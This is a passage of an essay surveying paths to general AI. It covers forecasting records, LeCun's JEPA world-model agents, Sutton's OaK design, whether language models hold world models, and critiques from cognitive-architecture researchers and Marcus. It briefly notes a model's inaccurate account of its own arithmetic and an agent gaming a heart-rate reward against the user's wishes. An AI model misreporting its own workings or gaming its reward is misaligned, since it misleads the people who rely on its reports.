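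How much weight expert doubt deserves depends on the experts' record, and their recent record is poor. Todd, a writer on AI, argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. In October 2026 he compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium problem was about 2054. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". He had also expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by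 September.

Company leaders, by contrast, slightly overestimated the pace of progress. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to eighteen. Other reviews found the same bias. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marked four of its five settled predictions as missed, including Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site selects the most prominent predictions, so its results are not a fair measure of anyone's judgement. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most forecasters, Todd included, were right that AI would not yet have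 large effects on employment or economic output.

This record is strong evidence against predictions that the methods of 2025 were about to stall, but weaker evidence on whether scale is sufficient. Todd credits the progress to continued gains from pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute (letting a model reason for longer before it answers) and agent scaffolding. Hoffmann's formula covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning and test-time compute also turn computation into ability, so a proponent of scale can fairly count them as forms of scaling. Scaffolding is software that surrounds the network with tools, stored notes and a control loop. People have to design it, unless models learn to do that too, and a score on a finished task does not separate its contribution from that of the weights.

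## The view that deep learning needs a designed agent with a world model

Some of the people who built modern deep learning agree that a machine should learn nearly everything from data, but doubt that predicting text will produce general intelligence at any scale. They would put learned networks inside an agent whose parts people design in advance. The central part is a world model, which learns to predict how the world will change, including in response to the agent's actions. Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks and founded Facebook's AI laboratory, has designed one such agent, and Rich Sutton has designed another.

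### Facebook's roadmap of 2015

*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) is an earlier plan from LeCun's laboratory and the roadmap that Kotseruba and Tsotsos mentioned in their survey. It identified two fundamental abilities, communication and learning. People need to be able to tell a machine what they want, and a machine that cannot learn will keep repeating its mistakes. The goal was a machine that learns new concepts through communication about as fast as a person with similar prior knowledge. For example, a machine that has mastered addition should learn subtraction easily.

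"A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence" proposes training a system in a simulated world made entirely of text. The system, called the Learner, interacts with a scripted Teacher, which sets tasks and gives rewards of 1 or −1, and with an Environment, a grid containing walls, water and objects such as apples. The Learner receives one stream of bits and sends another, and has to discover letters and words for itself. At first it earns rewards for repeating a command such as "I move" to the right recipient. Later the Teacher has it move three times, tells it that this is called "move three times", and expects it to apply "three times" to turning left without much further training. Finding an apple requires a loop of moving and looking, and asking the Teacher for directions is faster than searching at random. The Learner reads the Internet near the end of the curriculum. Its score is the number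 of new tasks it masters in a fixed time, so time spent on failed attempts lowers the score.

The roadmap described the training environment in much more detail than the machine that would learn in it. Mikolov and colleagues wrote that the learning methods of the time were inadequate because they could not store skills in long-term memory and combine them. Facebook released a version of the environment, CommAI-env, in 2016, and the Czech company GoodAI used it for the first round of a public competition in 2017. The most influential work to grow out of the environment was SCAN, a test by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni of whether networks can combine familiar commands in new ways.

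Language models later reversed the roadmap's curriculum. They were trained on Internet text first and to follow instructions afterwards, so they learned to communicate without the kindergarten stage. They still largely lack the other half of the plan, the ability to keep learning, because their weights normally stay fixed after training. The roadmap also conceded that a machine taught through language might lack skills that people gain by observing the world, and LeCun's case against language models starts from this limitation.

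### LeCun's case against language models

Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports LeCun's argument at a conference that July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In earlier talks he had supported this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and some two million optic nerve fibres each carry roughly one byte a second:

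$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\times10^{6} \approx 1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person many thousands of years to read. Bytes are a poor measure of information, though, because each moment of vision nearly repeats the last. LeCun answers that redundancy is useful because it lets a learner predict one part of its input from another. He has a harder time explaining why people blind from birth, who take in far less sensory data, are no less intelligent.

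LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability $e$ of making the answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, that is 37%. But the formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, and models trained to reason often notice their errors and correct them. The argument is also difficult to reconcile with the open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026. A world model that predicts the future step by step accumulates errors too, so the argument also counts against LeCun's alternative.

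### The six modules

LeCun's (2022) position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a designed agent with a world model. LeCun (2023) titled a slide about the design "Modular Cognitive Architecture for Objective-Driven AI", using Newell's vocabulary even though he expects deep learning to fill in most of the content. The design has six modules, which VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* illustrates with an agent that has to drive in a nail without a hammer.

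- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the sensors. Here it would pick out objects that are heavy and solid.
- The world model predicts the states that would follow from possible actions, such as swinging a stone at the nail.
- The cost module computes a single number for the agent's discomfort. One part of it, the intrinsic cost, is fixed by the designers and plays the role of pain or hunger. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.
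- Short-term memory records states and their costs, and the critic learns from these records.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task, for example by making perception look for hammer-like things.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* notes that every module is assumed to be differentiable, which means that one can calculate how a small change in its input would change its output. The calculus that trains a network can then improve a plan as well. The agent holds the weights still and moves the actions $a$ downhill on the predicted cost $C$:

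$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial a}$$

Planning of this kind is slow, so the agent also has a fast mode, in which the actor responds directly to what it perceives. The results of slow planning can train the fast mode until a practised skill no longer needs deliberation. Soar does something similar when it turns the result of work in a substate into a new rule.

The configurator is the least developed part of LeCun's proposed architecture. It is supposed to break a large task into subgoals, but LeCun left open how it would learn to do so.

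### Predicting representations instead of pixels

The world model is supposed to learn mostly by watching video. The obvious method, predicting the next frame pixel by pixel, makes a network spend effort on details nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns what the system has seen, $x$, into a representation $s_x$, a list of numbers. It turns what comes next, $y$, into another representation, $s_y$. A predictor network then tries to get from the first to the second, given the action $a$ if there is one. The energy is the distance $D$ between the predicted and the actual representation:

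$$E(x,a,y) = D\big(s_y,\ \mathrm{Pred}(s_x,a)\big)$$

Training lowers this energy for sequences that really occurred. The encoder can leave the leaves out of $s_y$, because nothing requires it to reproduce the image. (LeCun's full version adds a variable for whatever the past leaves undetermined, and takes the lowest energy over its possible values.)

To plan, the agent needs a goal, usually a photograph of how things should look at the end. It encodes that as $s_g$ and searches for the actions whose predicted outcome, $H$ steps ahead, comes closest:

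$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} D\big(\hat{s}_{H}(a_{1:H}),\ s_g\big)$$

The predicted cost is the distance between the predicted state and the goal. One common search method draws many random action sequences, runs each through the predictor, keeps the few with the lowest cost, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats. The agent takes the first action or two, then observes the result and plans again, which limits the damage from prediction errors.

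If the encoder gives every image the same representation, the prediction is always perfect and the energy is zero, but the model has learned nothing about the images. This failure is called collapse, and much of the research on these models is about preventing it. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) adds one term to the loss, which pushes the representations towards a normal distribution. The term projects them onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any departure from a bell curve along each, so a constant representation gets a large penalty.

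Maes and colleagues' model has only 15 million weights and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours. To test whether it had learned any physics, they measured its prediction error when an object suddenly jumped to another place or changed colour. The jump raised the error significantly in all three simulated environments, while the colour change had a weaker effect that was not significant. But the model could plan only a short way ahead, and it did worse than its rivals in the simplest environment, which has too little variety to fill out the bell-shaped cloud.

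### From V-JEPA 2 to AMI Labs

The largest early test came from Meta. The first V-JEPA, described in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), learned to predict the representations of hidden parts of videos. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) scaled this up to an encoder with a billion weights and more than a million hours of video. A small classifier using its representations reached 77.3% accuracy on a test of recognising hand movements and other motions.

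Watching videos does not teach a system what its own actions will do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, each frame paired with the position of the arm and gripper. The system then controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. Given one image of the goal, it brought the gripper to within 4 centimetres of the right place. It took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with four minutes for a system that planned by generating video, which supports LeCun's point about wasted detail. To have it pick up an object and put it elsewhere, however, people also had to provide two images of intermediate stages, which is work LeCun assigns to the configurator.

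LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. The company raised $1.03 billion in seed funding at a valuation of $3.5 billion when it was less than three months old (Bloomberg Government, *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). The company's most informative publication so far, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), deals with the problem of subgoals. *H-JEPA* stacks several world models, each taking steps twice as long as those of the level below. The top level plans towards the goal, and the first state it predicts becomes the subgoal for the next level down. This repeats until the lowest level produces actions.

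In one test, a simulated four-legged ant had to find its way through a maze. Planning on three levels succeeded in 73% of attempts, compared with 18% for a single level, and took less computation. The higher levels retained the ant's position but lost the pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead. Zhang and colleagues then tested the possible causes of the improvement separately. Planning on a single level but measuring the distance to the goal in the third level's representation succeeded in 22% of attempts. A three-level planner whose levels all shared one representation succeeded a little more than half as often as the full system. So dividing up the journey helped a good deal on its own, and abstract representations helped mainly when combined with it.

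Results were less encouraging on real robot videos, in which the room and lighting change from one recording to the next. The encoder kept the background, which is easy to predict, but discarded the robot, and the resulting plans were worthless. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training the representations so that the action taken between two frames could be recovered from them. The failure exposes a weakness in the idea behind JEPA, because what is predictable is not always what is important, and the designers had to build in the importance of actions themselves. Even after the fix, the team only compared its plans with recordings of experts and did not run them on a robot.

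The search also takes a lot of computation. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) reports that the standard planner starts with between 25 and 800 action sequences at each level and refines them over 30 to 90 rounds. The paper instead trains a network to propose good sequences in one pass and uses the world model to choose among them, which is close to LeCun's idea of turning slow planning into a fast habit.

Meta has continued separately. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion weights on data from 12 kinds of robot. (French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) counts this among AMI's work, but its authors list Meta and academic institutions.) The prediction error $L$ fell with training computation $C$ according to

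$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\,\alpha-\gamma\ln C}$$

where $E$ is again the irreducible part and the other letters are fitted constants. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion weights predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-weight models closely. In simulation, no model could push an object towards a target until training had used about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. This is the pattern that believers in scale would expect, here inside an agent that people designed. The curve also suggests that the models are close to the limit for their current data and training method.

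These systems implement only part of the agent proposed in 2022. They have perception, a world model and a search for actions, but their only cost is the distance to a goal image that a person supplies. They have no intrinsic cost or critic, and they can't choose their own tasks.

### Sutton's agent and OaK

Sutton starts from reward instead of video. In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (2022), he looked for what psychology, control theory, economics, neuroscience and AI all assume about an agent with a goal, and arrived at four parts. Perception condenses everything so far into a subjective state, which it updates from the previous state, the last action and the new observation:

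$$S_t = u(S_{t-1},\,A_{t-1},\,O_t)$$

A reactive policy turns that state into an action. A value function estimates how much reward lies ahead, so the agent can tell at once whether things have improved or worsened. A transition model, Sutton's name for a world model, predicts the state and reward an action will bring. The agent plans with this model in the background to improve the policy and value function.

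In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton objected to building in knowledge of the world. His four parts are consistent with that objection because they contain no such knowledge and would be the same for a squirrel and a stock trader. Someone who believes in scale can still ask why the four parts should be designed rather than learned.

In 2025 Sutton presented a fuller design called OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, such as walking until reaching a door. OaK is meant to invent its own options in a repeating cycle.

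1. The agent constructs a feature $x_i$, a number that describes some aspect of its state, for instance how near it is to a door.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature high without giving up too much reward along the way.
3. It learns an option that achieves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the option will end and how much reward it will collect.
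5. It plans with these models, so that one step of thought can cover a long stretch of behaviour. Features that prove useful become material for new ones.

Leaving out discounting, the subtask for feature $x_i$ is to choose a way of behaving, and a stopping time $\tau$, that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau} R_t + v(S_\tau) + \kappa\,x_i(S_\tau)\right]$$

The first two terms are the reward collected on the way and the estimated value of the state where the agent stops. The third is a bonus for reaching a state in which the feature is high, and $\kappa$ sets the size of that bonus. Because the reward collected on the way counts, an agent trying to reach the door will not walk through a fire to get there.

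LeCun left open the question of where subgoals come from, and OaK offers an answer. Its agent forms subgoals from what it has noticed, whereas H-JEPA's subgoals are points on the way to a goal that somebody supplied. H-JEPA has been implemented, but OaK was a plan when Sutton presented it. He said it needs networks that can learn continually without deteriorating and a good way to generate new features, and that neither was available yet.

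### Learning from experience

Sutton and David Silver made the wider argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expected records of what people have said and done to stop yielding large gains in fields such as mathematics and science. They wanted agents that have one continuous stream of experience instead of short conversations, act on the world as well as talk, are rewarded according to the measured consequences of their actions, and reason in whatever form works best, even if it is unlike human thought.

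The strongest argument is about rewards. When a person grades a model's proposal before anyone has tried it, the model cannot learn to do better than the grader can recognise. Basing the reward on the result, such as how a cake tastes or how a student does in an exam, removes that limit. The main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with around 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs.

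A proof checker gives feedback in seconds, but a change to a school curriculum may take ten years to show its effects. Silver and Sutton propose that the agent use a world model to predict such effects, but it must learn that model from the same slow experience. Someone must also choose what to measure. An agent rewarded for lowering a user's resting heart rate may do so in ways the user would hate. Silver and Sutton suggest combining many measurements in a reward function that adapts to what users report. This brings back human judgement, but at a later and better-informed stage.

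Part of Silver and Sutton's programme is already common practice, in the reinforcement learning that produced models such as R1-Zero. But that training happens before release, and the model stops learning once it is deployed, which is what they most want to change.

### Comparison with the Common Model of Cognition

Both designs are cognitive architectures in the sense used in the first section, because they fix a set of parts and leave the content to be learned. They differ from the Common Model in which parts they include and how much they leave to learning.

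| Role | Common Model of Cognition | LeCun's agent | Sutton's agent, with OaK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the senses | Perception module | Perception network, learned | State-update function, learned |
| Holding the current situation | Working memory, a fixed store | Short-term memory, a fixed store | Subjective state, content learned |
| Choosing actions | Procedural memory: rules learned, or written by hand in practice | Actor: fast policy learned, search method fixed | Policy and options, learned |
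| Keeping facts and past events | Declarative memory: content learned, or written by hand in practice | No separate long-term store | No separate long-term store |
| Predicting consequences | No module of its own | World model, learned | Transition model and option models, learned |
| Judging outcomes | Reward signal that adjusts the rules | Intrinsic cost fixed by hand, critic learned | Reward given from outside, value function learned |
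| Directing the whole | Cognitive cycle, fixed | Configurator, meant to be learned | Learning and planning procedures fixed, subtasks learned |

The two newer designs, LeCun's and Sutton's, make prediction central, while the Common Model leaves it to long sequences of cycles. But the newer designs have no counterpart to declarative memory. An ACT-R model can store a single fact as a chunk and retrieve it later. In LeCun's and Sutton's agents, long-term knowledge has to be stored in the weights, which usually takes many examples. This is a serious omission, because an agent needs to remember facts it encounters only once, such as where it left an object.

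LeCun proposed that people can deliberate about only one thing at once because each person has a single world model, which the configurator sets up for one task at a time. The Common Model derives a similar limit from a cycle that makes one decision at a time. But nobody has tested LeCun's version against human timing or errors, as Anderson tested ACT-R, and almost all the evidence for LeCun's and Sutton's designs is about engineering.

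### Whether language and video models already have world models

If networks trained only to predict text or video acquire a world model anyway, there is less need to design an agent around one. The dispute is hard to settle partly because people use "world model" so loosely. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the term has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks. It can mean that a network's internal numbers track the state of something, that its predictions stay correct when circumstances change, or that it can predict what a particular action would do.

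There is good evidence that networks can track a state. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A simple second network could then read the position of the pieces from the transformer's internal vectors with an error of under 2%. When the researchers altered those vectors to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to suit it, so the transformer was using the information.

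LeCun also underestimated what models can learn from text. In a January 2022 interview, he said that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. Language models were getting this example right within about a year.

A model can make correct predictions even if its world model is inaccurate. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through New York. The models nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map implied by their answers contained impossible streets. When the researchers forced a detour at about one turn in a hundred, the model trained on shortest routes completed only around two-thirds of its journeys. A model trained on random routes performed much better, which suggests that narrow training data caused much of the problem and that next-token prediction does not always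 produce an inaccurate world model.

A 2025 study by Vafa and different colleagues found a similar gap in physics. A transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' paths accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, the formulas that best described its predictions did not match Newton's law of gravitation, and they differed from one set of solar systems to another.

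The results for video are also mixed. Bingyi Kang and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on simple simulated objects and found that they imitated the nearest training example instead of applying a general law. After training on balls of one colour and squares of another, a generator given a ball in the squares' colour would turn it into a square. Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind had more success with Dreamer 4 (2025), which learned to simulate the game Minecraft from recorded play. An agent that practised only inside this simulation then mined diamonds in the real game, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learns to reconstruct images, so it counts against the claim in AMI's statement of aims, reposted as Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), that generative approaches do not work well on real-world sensor data, though Minecraft is much less messy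 than the real world.

JEPA models have weaknesses too. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, reported that V-JEPA told possible from impossible events 98% of the time on a test called IntPhys. They found that video generators and language models that take video did little better than guessing on the same test. But on the harder IntPhys 2, released a few months later, most models of every kind scored close to chance, while people were nearly perfect.

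In Zholus and colleagues' tests on real robots, neither approach did better at both tasks. RoboJEPA's largest model succeeded in 67% of trials at grasping an object and 27% at picking one up and placing it. The π0.5 model, which builds on a pretrained vision-language model and produces actions without searching through predicted futures, succeeded in 5% of trials at grasping and 53% at picking up and placing. The comparison is loose because one system received a picture of the goal and the other a written instruction.

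In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals, each requiring many steps, must contain a predictive model of its environment. They also proved that one can extract this model from the actions the agent chooses for different goals. The better the agent and the longer the goals, the more accurate the model has to be. The proof assumes that the agent can observe its environment completely, which is not true in the real world. The result supports LeCun and Sutton's view that an agent needs a world model, but it does not imply that anyone has to build one as a separate part, because any agent that capable would have to acquire one however it was trained.

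## The view that deep learning belongs inside a cognitive architecture

LeCun's and Sutton's agents have no separate store for facts and past events. Builders of cognitive architectures consider such a store essential. They argue that a mind also needs deliberate control, to hold back a first response and work through alternatives, and the ability to learn while it works and retain what it learns. A trained network can supply perception, language and a great deal of knowledge, but in their view other mechanisms have to supply the rest. For example, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists limits that remain in current systems and proposes a design with separate working, episodic and semantic memories and a module for self-monitoring. Advocates of hybrid or "neurosymbolic" AI make a related case for combining networks, which recognise patterns, with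 symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules.

### Rosenbloom's comparison

Paul Rosenbloom has made the most systematic comparison of the two approaches, though he is not neutral, since he has worked on cognitive architectures himself. Rosenbloom (2025) recounts in *In Search of Insight* that Newell supervised his doctorate and then persuaded him to stay and work on Soar. He later developed the cognitive architecture Sigma. He uses five criteria to compare cognitive theories, meaning symbolic architectures and their hybrids, with generative theories, chiefly large language models.

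- **Fidelity** is how accurately a theory matches the phenomena it is about, and how well evidence supports its separate parts.
- **Lawfulness** is whether the theory is coherent and consists of general principles.
- **Usability** is whether people and computers can work with the theory. It must have all the parts needed to answer the questions put to it (completeness), yield answers in a feasible time (tractability) and be clear.
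- **Beauty** combines clarity with what Rosenbloom calls exuberance, which means covering a great deal with a small theory.
- **Comprehensiveness** is whether the theory covers its whole domain, which here is everything a mind can do.

He applies the criteria first to the bare architectures and then to complete systems, with their knowledge or trained weights in place.

| Criterion | Bare architectures | Complete systems |
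|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Hard to judge for either kind | Testable for both, though generative systems are easier to compare on shared benchmarks |
| Lawfulness | Generative ahead | Cognitive ahead |
| Usability: completeness | Cognitive ahead | Generative ahead |
| Usability: tractability and simplicity | Generative ahead | Cognitive ahead |
| Beauty | Cognitive ahead on breadth, generative on clarity | Generative ahead on breadth, cognitive on clarity |
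| Comprehensiveness | Cognitive ahead | Generative ahead |

Rosenbloom's main finding is that cognitive architectures are more complete than generative systems as architectures, but generative systems are more complete once trained. ACT-R and Soar have more kinds of memory, learning and reasoning than a transformer does. But a typical model built in either architecture contains little knowledge and handles a narrow class of tasks, and a language model has learned from a large part of what people have written.

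Deep learning does worse on lawfulness and simplicity because, although a transformer is easy to describe, its trained weights are hard to interpret. Rosenbloom suspects the disorder inside generative systems contributes to their hallucinations, the fluent false statements they sometimes produce.

Both reversals come largely from how the systems get their content. People write much of a cognitive system's content by hand, which keeps it orderly but small. Rosenbloom admits that this hand coding reflects gaps in the architectures' ability to learn. The architectures are therefore clearer partly because they learn less, and one that learned as much as a language model might be just as hard to read. The transformer, in turn, may be simple partly because it is incomplete. Rosenbloom expects that completing either kind of system could dramatically change how the two compare.

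His remarks on fidelity also support the opposing view. He suggests that it may be easier to make a broad, rough theory more accurate than to widen a narrow, accurate one. He has long seen Soar this way, but the same reasoning supports starting from a language model and training it further on human behaviour, which is how the model Centaur was built.

The comparison is qualitative, and its results depend on what counts as part of the architecture. Rosenbloom credits an architecture with planning if its designers built in a mechanism for it. If a network learns to plan, he treats that ability as variable content stored in the weights, so the architecture is still rated as lacking it. This is a reasonable way to compare designs, but it cannot show that a trained network needs the missing mechanism added. Rosenbloom says only time will tell whether the gaps in generative architectures are inherent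 or a sign of immaturity.

### Intuition and deliberate thought

Rosenbloom considers the most important gaps in pure generative architectures to be online learning (learning during use) and what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 2, which is slow, deliberate thought. He says these architectures have only System 1, which reacts quickly. Newell had made a similar distinction between knowledge search, which retrieves what one already knows, and problem-space search, which tries out possible steps and compares where they lead.

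Rosenbloom suggests that generative systems may have to learn from an enormous number of cases to make up for not being able to work through the possibilities internally. A system that can work through combinations of steps does not need to have seen each one before. A Soar agent that can count up from three, for instance, does not need an example of every sum.

Ron Sun reaches a similar position from psychology in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (2024). He developed Clarion, a cognitive architecture in which every subsystem has an implicit level, made of neural networks, and an explicit level, made of symbols and rules. He argues that language models correspond to the implicit level, which covers intuition and instinct, because both are associative, pick up statistical regularities from repeated experience, rely on similarity and follow rules only loosely. People also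 have explicit thought, which can follow a rule exactly even when the conclusion looks wrong, and Sun thinks this requires a second kind of process.

His evidence includes errors that people and models share. In one study he cites, a language model, like people, reasoned more accurately when the logically correct conclusion was also believable. In another, a model correctly predicted other people's false beliefs 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. These studies date from 2022 and 2023, and the resemblance may not have lasted. Thomson and Bastian (2023), in *Integrating Cognitive Architectures with Foundation Models*, cite evidence that GPT-4 showed fewer of the human biases found in earlier models. If human-like biases are a sign of intuition, their decline weakens the case for classing language models as intuition alone.

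The System 1 claim is harder to defend for reasoning models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation per token. When it writes out intermediate steps, each step becomes input for the next, and the text serves as working memory. Rosenbloom concedes that prompting a model to write such steps, known as chain-of-thought prompting, adds a limited form of System 2, as does reinforcement learning from human ratings. Models such as R1-Zero go further. During training, they learn to check a step, abandon an approach and try another, which is recognisably problem-space search carried out in writing. It is also hard to see how systems that only react could have solved the open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026.

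So the claim is still true of a bare transformer but no longer true of the best systems built from one. R1-Zero gained the ability through training and a simple loop that feeds each token back in, without an added planning module. Believers in scale had predicted this.

Sun's version of the claim is harder to refute because his distinction between explicit and implicit knowledge does not depend on speed. He describes explicit knowledge as symbolic and precise, and implicit knowledge as approximate and spread over many units. Reasoning for longer does not make a model's knowledge explicit in this sense. Anyone can inspect the symbols in its written steps, but the same associative network produces every step, and nothing guarantees that it will apply a rule the same way each time.

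Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested this in 2025 with puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. The reasoning models' accuracy collapsed beyond a certain number of disks, even when the prompt supplied the procedure. The test was severe because $n$ disks take at least $2^n - 1$ moves, or 1,023 for ten disks, and the models had to write out every move. Few people could do that without a mistake, but a production system could do it easily, as could a language model that wrote and ran a short program. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, conclude from such failures that reliable reasoning needs a logical solver separate from the language model. The experiment supports this for long, exact procedures but provides little evidence about reasoning in general.

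System 2 also includes metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers often describe it as missing from AI, but that prompting models to reflect on their reasoning notably improves their results and makes their statements of uncertainty more faithful. *Position* (2026), which argues that general intelligence needs an explicit memory like the one the human hippocampus supports, accepts that recent models correct themselves very well. But it cites evidence that their expressions of doubt are a learned pattern of speech and do not reflect what they know. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that models lack independent monitoring. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59 fits this view. A model can evidently catch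 errors in its written reasoning without an accurate view of the computation that produced it.

### Learning from a few examples

Kenneth Forbus, who develops an architecture called Companions, bases his argument on data efficiency, the amount of data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. In *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, he calculates that a person would need about 6,800 years to see as much Go as AlphaGo did. AlphaZero needed less data, but a person playing about twelve games a day would still take nearly 4,800 years to play its 21 million training games. A human assistant, by contrast, can learn a routine office task without hundreds of examples. Forbus wants machines to learn from the same amount and kind of instruction as an apprentice, and to build each lesson on earlier ones.

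Cognitive architectures can learn quickly because they store examples whole. In a method called instance-based learning, an ACT-R model saves each case as a chunk in declarative memory and judges a new case by retrieving similar ones. Leaving out random noise and the effects of context, the activation of chunk $i$ is

$$A_i = \ln\Big(\sum_k t_{ik}^{-d}\Big) + P\sum_l M_{il}$$

The first term sums over the past uses of the chunk, where $t_{ik}$ is the time since use $k$ and $d$ sets how fast memories fade. In the second term, $M_{il}$ is zero if slot $l$ of the chunk matches the new case and negative if it does not, and $P$ sets how much mismatches matter. The model can use a chunk immediately after storing it, whereas gradient descent changes each weight only slightly per example.

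Thomson and Bastian describe such a model that learned to recognise attacks on a computer network. Given as few as one example of each of nine kinds of attack and nine examples of normal traffic, from a training set of 175,000, it did about as well as standard machine-learning methods such as decision trees. But the data were prepared measurements of each connection, so the model did not have to work out what to measure. Thomson and Bastian concede that the method does not scale unless old examples are discarded or merged, because the memory becomes too large to search.

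Hybrids can also learn from less data. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes work by Jiayuan Mao, who used a network to recognise coloured objects and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. By her account, a pure network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many to match it and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many. The hybrid needs so much less data because its designers already knew what sort of reasoning the questions required.

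Forbus wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and his comparison now needs qualifying. A person who learns an office task in an afternoon draws on years of earlier learning, and a language model likewise draws on its earlier training. A user can often teach it a new task with a paragraph of instructions and an example or two. The total training data still far exceeds what a person encounters in a lifetime, but the model can need very little more to learn another task. However, the learning lasts only for one conversation because the model's weights do not change. For this reason, Sun does not count prompting as true one-shot learning.

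### Marcus's ten concerns

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist then at New York University, gathered many of these complaints in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), a widely read critique that listed ten concerns. He argued that deep learning needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, had no natural way to represent hierarchical structure and struggled with open-ended inference. He also argued that it was opaque, made little use of prior knowledge, could not distinguish causes from correlations and assumed a stable world. Its answers could not be fully trusted, he wrote, and engineers found it hard to build on. He did not want to abandon deep learning, which he compared to a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and pliers.

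He traced many of these problems to experiments he had run in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks then copied other even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, turning 15 into 14, for example. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never needed to produce a final 1. A person would see that the rule is to copy the input, but the networks had learned only to fill in gaps between the cases they had seen.

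Progress since 2018 has most clearly answered Marcus's concern about open-ended inference. His examples included whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or the pin. He thought deep learning had little to offer on such questions, and knew of nobody who had tried to use it on them. Language models now answer them easily. Marcus also said deep learning had no mechanism for learning a word from its definition, such as "schmister" for a sister over 10 and under 21. Language models can do this too. Transfer has also improved. The Atari-playing systems he criticised failed when someone moved the paddle slightly, whereas one language model can now write, translate and program.

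Other concerns remain. Researchers can explain how a model adds two numbers, but not most of what it does. Models also make things up, and *Position* reports that this is still common with very long or unusual inputs. Models whose weights stay fixed after training still work better in a stable world than in a changing one.

Belle and Marcus's 2026 list is shorter, with six limitations: difficulty with structured reasoning, the need for data, the difficulty of adding expert knowledge, opacity, the lack of guarantees, and poor performance when conditions differ from those in training. Open-ended inference is no longer a separate item. The items about guarantees and opacity are the best supported, because a network that outputs probabilities can always give some weight to an answer that breaks a rule. The case on reasoning is weaker because it depends mostly on studies from 2018 to mid-2025,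 and the models have changed a great deal since then.

### The scaling objection and the architects' answer

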